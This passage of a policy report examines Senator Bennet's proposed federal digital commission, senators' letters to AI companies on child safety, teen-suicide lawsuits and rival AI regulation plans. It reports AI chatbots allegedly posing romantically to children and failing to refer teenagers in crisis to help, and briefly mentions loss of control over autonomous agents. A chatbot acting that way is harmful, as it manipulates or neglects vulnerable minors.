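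The senators argued that Meta had a financial incentive to keep children talking, "including by posing as a child's girlfriend", and cited reports that its leaders had become impatient with safety measures that made chatbots "boring". Several of their 11 questions asked for commitments, such as no romantic relationships between chatbots and children, no targeted advertising to users under 18, and more research on how chatbots affect children's development. Others asked for documents or details, including the updated guidelines, the names of the people or teams who had approved the originals, and Meta's procedures for a child at risk of self-harm.

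These questions were more specific than Bennet's in 2023 because the senators could ask about the leaked guidelines. But they gave Meta less than two weeks to answer, releasing the letter on 20 August with a deadline of 1 September, a public holiday.

Semafor, a news site, published Meta's first response that morning in Chalfant's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (2025). A spokesperson said Meta had clear policies against content that sexualises children and had removed "erroneous" notes from the underlying document. The response did not explain how the notes had got into the guidelines or who had approved them, which was one of the senators' main questions.

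At the end of August, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. These changes match some of the senators' requests, but others were also pressing Meta to act. Hawley opened an investigation within days of the Reuters report, and 44 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to AI companies on 25 August.

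Hawley had more leverage than Bennet because he chaired a Judiciary subcommittee that could hold hearings. Even so, Zuckerberg declined to testify, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Hawley's office.

Other senators wrote to companies on the subject without Bennet. CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025) reported that Welch and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, wrote to three makers of companion apps in April 2025. That December, Britt, Schatz, Coons and James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, wrote to eight AI companies. They wanted regular public reports on models' risks and long-term research into chatbots' psychological effects on users, according to *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), from Britt's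 office.

### What has happened to children who use chatbots?

When Bennet first wrote, the evidence of danger to children came mainly from experiments by adults. Families have since sued over the deaths of teenagers. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI over his death.

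One of the cases involved a girl from Thornton, in Bennet's state of Colorado, who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year (McQue, 2026, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in several states, including Colorado. As a result, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

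The companies have introduced many of the protections that Bennet asked about. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations that November. But in October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Its testers found that the product "failed to reliably recommend" that teenagers in crisis contact a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide and self-harm, as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

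Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies. It points out that no federal law specifically requires these companies to test their products for harm to children, so a company could still answer no to Bennet's 2023 question about assessments without breaking a specific rule. The group also warns that Character.AI's October 2026 bankruptcy will not remove its technology from the market, because Disney was preparing to license it.

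Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, is more sceptical of new rules. She argues that age verification and blanket bans have not worked for social media and would cut children off from useful tools. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce inconsistent rules. The companies are helping to write some of those bills, and McQue found that they were trying to exempt some of their main products.

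In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they build, test, monetise and safeguard their chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). They included Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, four of the five companies Bennet had written to in March 2023. The FTC's questions overlapped with his, but the companies were legally required to answer the FTC.

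Congress has moved more slowly. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 22–0 in April 2026 for a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, as The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) reported. Hawley and Britt, who had signed the letter to Meta, both sponsored the bill.

### Did the letters work as oversight?

Bennet's letters added to the public record by gathering scattered news stories into one account and setting out questions that journalists and other officials could use. However, the record is mostly one-sided. In its August 2025 release on the Meta letter, his office listed his 2023 letters on children and labelling and described his requests but not the companies' answers.

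Bennet could have published a comparison of the AI companies' replies. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this with car makers after asking 20 of them in 2013 how they protected their vehicles from hackers. Sixteen answered, and his 2015 report showed that most of their practices were weak. He introduced a bill on car security a few months later. With a similar report from Bennet, parents could have seen which AI companies had assessed the risks to children before releasing a chatbot. Companies would also have had a reason to give better answers than their competitors.

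There is no good evidence that any of the letters changed a company's behaviour. The companies did adopt labels, parental controls and election policies, but they were also facing lawsuits, regulators, state legislatures and bad publicity. The clearest test is a letter on a different subject. As Axios noted, Bennet had urged Apple and Google to ban TikTok from their app stores. They kept it until January 2025, when a law Congress had passed the previous year took effect. They restored it in February, after the Trump administration assured them it would not punish them.

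The letters fit more closely with Bennet's bills. His March 2023 letter asked about safety features for children and audits of AI models, and two months later he added both subjects to the commission bill. His office was already preparing the bill when he described the companies' replies to Axios, so this does not prove that the replies shaped the text. In his first letter to Schumer that August, he also returned to the themes of his labelling letter.

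In June 2023, Bennet asked when a developer would delay a release. That now looks like his most far-sighted question, because the Federal Digital Commission he proposed in September 2026 would take part of that decision away from the companies.

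## Why has the commission bill not passed, and what are its rivals?

No congressional committee has held a hearing or a vote on the commission bill. Republican opposition explains only part of this, because Bennet also failed to persuade the leaders of his own party, which controlled the Senate from May 2022, when he first introduced the bill, until the second version lapsed in January 2025.

### What happened to each version?

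| Version | Number | Sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 12 May 2022 | S. 4201 | Bennet | Stayed in the Commerce Committee; lapsed in January 2023 |
| House, 2022 | H.R. 7858 | Welch | Stayed in committee; lapsed in January 2023 |
| Senate, 18 May 2023 | S. 1671 | Bennet and Welch | Stayed in committee; lapsed in January 2025 |
| Plan of 23 September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Bennet and Welch | None so far |

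Bennet had no Senate cosponsor in 2022. *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2024) credits both men with introducing the legislation that year, which is accurate if Welch's House bill is counted. When Welch moved to the Senate in January 2023, Bennet gained a cosponsor there, but the bill lost its House sponsor.

It is unclear whether the bill was formally reintroduced in 2026. Keith reported on 24 September that Bennet and Welch had reintroduced the Digital Platform Commission Act. The day before, however, the headline of a news release from Bennet's office, carried by Targeted News Service, said they were releasing a "proposal" for a Federal Digital Commission. Keith used the old name and old statements, so he may have been working from the 2023 text. The Senate numbers every bill on introduction, but neither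 Keith's article nor the headline gives a number.

The uncertainty matters mainly for what Bennet introduces in the next Congress. The press release's subtitle mentions the power to review frontier models and pause their release, along with penalties of up to 15 percent of "a firm's" global revenue in the previous year. That wording suggests a cap based on the whole company's revenue, which would settle one of the ambiguities in the 2023 text, but a subtitle is weak evidence of how the sponsors would draft the clause.

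### Why did a Democratic Senate let the bill die twice?

Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She could have given Bennet's bill a hearing at any time. Her main project was a national privacy law, and in April 2024 she and a House Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, published a draft that the FTC would enforce through a new bureau. This was the "stronger FTC" approach that Bennet rejects. Her committee approved several AI bills that summer, including one to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, but took no action on his.

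Bennet also had few allies to put pressure on her. Only Welch joined him in introducing the 2023 bill, and Axios predicted that a new agency would be a "tough sell" to Republicans who dislike big government. Lindsey Graham was a Republican who supported a new agency, but he and Elizabeth Warren introduced their own commission bill in July 2023, two months after Bennet's. Senators who wanted a digital regulator were therefore divided between two bills.

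More sponsors might not have been enough to pass Bennet's bill. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, from Amy Klobuchar and the Iowa Republican Chuck Grassley, would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but Schumer never brought it to the Senate floor. That bill had sponsors from both parties, relied on existing enforcers and dealt with one problem, while Bennet's was far broader and had much less support.

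The bill's breadth probably hurt it too. A single agency for competition, children, privacy, speech and AI gives critics of regulation in any of these areas a reason to oppose it. Bennet and his allies saw the breadth as a strength. In their joint letter to Schumer, Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) warned against "narrow legislative fixes" and argued that dividing oversight among several agencies would leave gaps for companies to exploit. That is a reasonable argument about how to regulate the industry, but a comprehensive plan is much harder to get 60 votes for than a narrow one.

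### Why did Schumer's AI forums produce no agency?

Bennet called for an agency in interviews during the week of Schumer's first AI Insight Forum, held on 13 September 2023. According to his office, he told Fox News that an agency could not move at "light speed" but would be quicker than Congress, and that it could create "a new common law" for the industry. Common law develops through decisions in individual cases, so the phrase fits awkwardly with his complaint that the FTC works case by case. He presumably meant that the commission would revise its rules gradually as it gained experience.

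Six days after the forum, Bennet (2023) wrote to Schumer that "everyone seemed to agree" on the need for a comprehensive regulatory framework, but he presented the new agency only as his own view. His press release the next day was less careful and described a "growing consensus" for an independent regulator. Axios' *Bennet pitches his AI agency* (2023) reported that Schumer had found support for an agency in the room but had not fully backed the idea himself. Most of the speakers were executives, researchers and advocates, who had no votes in the Senate.

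The letter also cited the FTC as a good example of Congress creating an agency to meet new economic conditions. The example did not help Bennet's case, because Schumer could have answered that the FTC already existed.

Schumer had held nine forums by early December. Bennet, Graham, Warren and Welch issued their joint letter on 23 January 2024, while Schumer's group was preparing its recommendations. The four senators named both of their bills and did not choose between them. This let them appear united, but it left Schumer without a single text to support.

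In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, published a roadmap for AI policy. They recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research and asked Senate committees to look for gaps in existing law, but did not propose a new regulator.

The group's process explains much of this result. Two of its four members were Republicans, so the roadmap could include only what members of both parties would sign. The forums had collected opinions on general questions but had not produced a bill to amend or vote on. The roadmap handed the work to the committees, so the question of a regulator went back to the Commerce Committee, where Bennet's bill had already been waiting for a year. The Senate also had only about six months left before the 2024 election, and Republicans controlled the House.

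Schumer could have pressed the committees harder, and because of the letters he could point to a Republican, Graham. But he would have had to spend floor time on a bill that the House was very unlikely to pass.

### How do the rival plans compare?

By the autumn of 2026, Bennet's plan was competing with several others. The table covers the main ones.

| Plan | Who would regulate | Whom | Licence or approval before release | Penalties | Effect on state law |
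|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission bill (2023) | New five-member commission | Digital platforms | No | Up to 15% of global revenue | Mostly leaves it in place |
| Bennet–Welch plan (2026) | New Federal Digital Commission | Large technology companies, including frontier AI developers | Review of frontier models; power to pause a release | Up to 15% of global revenue | Unclear |
| Graham–Warren bill (2023) | New commission | Online platforms | Licence for the largest platforms, not for each product | Fines and loss of the licence | No blanket preemption |
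| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Developers of advanced AI | Approval before deployment; ban on superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison | Unclear |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | The federal government | AI companies | Power to block unsafe models | Unclear | Overrides state AI laws |
| White House accord (2026) | The companies, with outside auditors | Companies that signed | No | None | None |

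**The Graham–Warren bill**, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, is the closest to Bennet's. Its commission would also deal with competition, privacy and consumer protection, and the sponsors added national security. The main difference is that the largest platforms would need a licence to operate, which the commission could revoke after repeated and serious violations. Revocation is in theory a stronger sanction than a fine, but a regulator would rarely dare to shut down a service with 200 million American users, so the commission would probably rely mostly on fines.

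A licence would also increase the risk of political pressure. Since the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, a president could dismiss commissioners who refused to threaten the licence of a platform that carried his critics. Bennet's 2023 design is safer on this point because it has no licences. His 2026 plan brings back some of the risk, because a president could press the commission to pause a rival company's model or approve a friendly company's.

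**The Sanders–Casar bill**, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came out on the same day as the Bennet–Welch plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence, which the sponsors define as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced AI until the new department had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems.

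The definition would be hard to apply in court, because AI systems already exceed most people at some mental tasks and fall short at others, and a judge would have to decide how many tasks count. The prison terms are similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, as Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* pointed out. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, though the DeepMind employee said he was not speaking for the company.

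Bennet's plan is much more moderate than the Sanders–Casar bill, which would first stop a whole category of development. His commission would judge particular models and could pause their release. That could make his plan easier to defend to senators who worry about Chinese competition. But it would do less about accidents during testing, such as the summer's OpenAI incidents, because a review before release might come after the dangerous work had happened.

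Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington, went further in October 2026 by proposing a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a charter and renew it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reported that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Jayapal has not introduced a bill, and her framework does not define "AI company".

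Bennet wants one agency to supervise both social media and AI, and accepts that a company may run both. Jayapal's plan would bar chartered AI companies from search and social media, so Google and Meta could not continue in their present form.

The Senate draft is the rival that most threatens Bennet's plan, because it offers similar powers over AI models without requiring agreement on a platform regulator. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, and Bennet has opposed overriding them by executive order. The negotiators ran out of time, and the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package.

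Cantwell published her own framework on 7 October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency inside the Commerce Department, would write safety standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors would check that developers met the federal safeguards before releasing a model. Developers would also have to report incidents, including any loss of control over autonomous agents.

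The incident reports would fill a gap in Bennet's 2023 bill, which would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. But NIST writes standards and tests products, and is not a regulator. Other agencies decide whether to make its standards binding, so Cantwell would still need to find an enforcer. The bipartisan AI Systems Transparency Act gives enforcement to the FTC, which would also suit Cantwell, given her record on privacy.

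The White House prefers voluntary measures. Under the accord of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and independent committees to review the auditors' findings. The White House has also considered an industry-backed watchdog. In October it created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, is one of his deputies.

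The administration has not left the companies entirely alone. The same month, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their recent security incidents. Because the subpoenas came after the incidents, Bennet could cite them to support his argument that regulators react too late. His opponents could cite them as proof that an existing agency has the enforcement power to act.

Some of Bennet's natural allies outside Congress have not asked for a new agency. In September 2026 a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards and independent audits. The coalition insisted that the government, not the companies, should set the standards, but did not say which part of the government. Since 2023 the debate has moved towards Bennet's position on what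 powers to create, but not on who should hold them.

### Would a federal law replace Colorado's?

Bennet has opposed stopping states from regulating AI before Congress does. On 1 July 2025 he was one of 99 senators who voted to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, with one opposed. When Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that December, Bennet objected on Colorado's behalf.

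Bennet has been less enthusiastic about Colorado's own AI law. The law, passed in 2024, originally required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, loan or home, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Technology companies complained about the cost and the vague terms. In May 2025 Bennet joined Governor Jared Polis, Phil Weiser and other Colorado Democrats in asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, so it had not yet taken effect when Trump's order singled it out for criticism. Bennet's position is therefore that Colorado should be free to write such a law, even if it did not get this one right.

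He has been less clear about what should happen after Congress acts. There are two main options:

- With a **ceiling**, the federal rule replaces state rules on the same subject. If Congress required an audit every year, Colorado could not ask for one every six months.
- With a **floor**, the federal rule is a minimum. Colorado could still require the extra audit.

The 2023 commission bill has no general preemption clause, so its rules would be closer to a minimum that states could exceed. Courts could still set aside a state law that made it impossible to comply with a federal rule or that obstructed the rule's purpose. Companies would probably bring such cases often, since states also regulate many of the commission's likely subjects, including algorithms and children's privacy.

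Bennet's favourite precedents differ on whether federal law overrides state law. Federal law largely displaces state rules on aviation safety, which the FAA regulates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rules set a minimum, and states can give borrowers more protection. The FDA's record is mixed. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocks many state lawsuits over its safety, but a year later it held that federal approval of a brand-name drug did not block such a lawsuit.

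Industry groups want a federal AI law that prevents states from setting stricter rules. Responding to Cantwell's framework in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal AI law has to be "unifying" and "preemptive" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

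The underlying complaint, that a small company has to find out which state AI laws apply to it, is more persuasive than the estimate. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The ARI coalition answers that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Recent history supports that worry, because the states have passed AI laws while Congress has mostly failed to.

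Industry and many Republicans mainly want federal AI legislation to set a ceiling, which would stop states from imposing stricter rules. The 2023 commission bill would give companies a new regulator and leave most state rules in place, which is the worst combination from their point of view. If Bennet offered a ceiling, he might attract Republicans, but he would lose groups that want states to keep their powers, and he would have to explain the change to Colorado.

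The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, shows how hard it is to agree on whether federal AI rules should limit state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their original text would have barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released an outline that would instead let states exceed the federal requirements, which made the bill more attractive to Democrats. Obernolte, its only Republican author, had not agreed to the new version by the end of the month, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

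### What will the Democratic majorities change?

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with a few House races still undecided at the start of December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

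When the new majorities take over on 3 January 2027, Democrats will chair every committee, decide which bills get hearings and hold the power to subpoena, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) explain in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Committees could then compel AI companies to hand over the kind of information Bennet could only request in his letters. Evidence of what existing agencies had missed would strengthen his case for a new one.

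The commission bill could finally get a hearing, but Bennet would have to persuade Cantwell, who is in line to return as chair of the Commerce Committee. She left his bill in committee in two Congresses and now has a rival framework that relies on NIST. He might have more success offering his commission as the enforcer that her framework lacks.

Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee on AI, which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who ran against him for leader, had supported. In the House, some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because they want to protect their own jurisdictions. A new agency would raise similar problems, since each committee that oversees an existing regulator would want authority over the new one.

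The filibuster will still block most bills with fewer than 60 votes. Democrats will need at least four Republicans to reach 60, and more if any Democrat objects. Some AI-related legislation can get that many votes. In November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on permits and energy costs that would affect data centres. But that bill deals with electricity prices, which worry voters in both parties, and does not create a regulator.

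Budget reconciliation avoids the filibuster but would not help much, because it is limited to taxes and spending, and Senate rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Congress could use it to fund an agency, but not to give the agency power to make rules for platforms or review AI models. A simple majority of the Senate could also abolish the filibuster. The House and Senate could then pass the commission bill, but the president could still veto it.

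A veto is the larger obstacle. To override one, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump promised in September that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the growth of the AI industry, according to Lau and colleagues. He has nevertheless signed one narrow technology law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. He might sign a targeted bill on children or incident reporting, but he is much less likely to sign one that creates a commission with power over the largest companies.

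Democrats could attach parts of the plan to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill, but he might still veto it. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230. Congress overrode him with large majorities in both parties, but members were voting for military pay and weapons, and Republicans might insist on removing a platform regulator before passing the bill.

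Passing the commission bill would also have a drawback for its sponsors, because Trump would nominate the commissioners if it became law in 2027. Senate Democrats could reject his nominees, but most of the commission's deadlines start only when the Senate confirms a third member, so a long dispute would leave the agency with almost nothing to do. If they accepted his nominees, he could dismiss any who displeased him. Some Democrats may prefer to wait for a president of their own party.

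Bennet's Senate term ends 17 days before Trump's presidency does. Unless Trump signs the bill or Congress overrides his veto, Bennet will have to win re-election in 2028 to be in the Senate when it becomes law.
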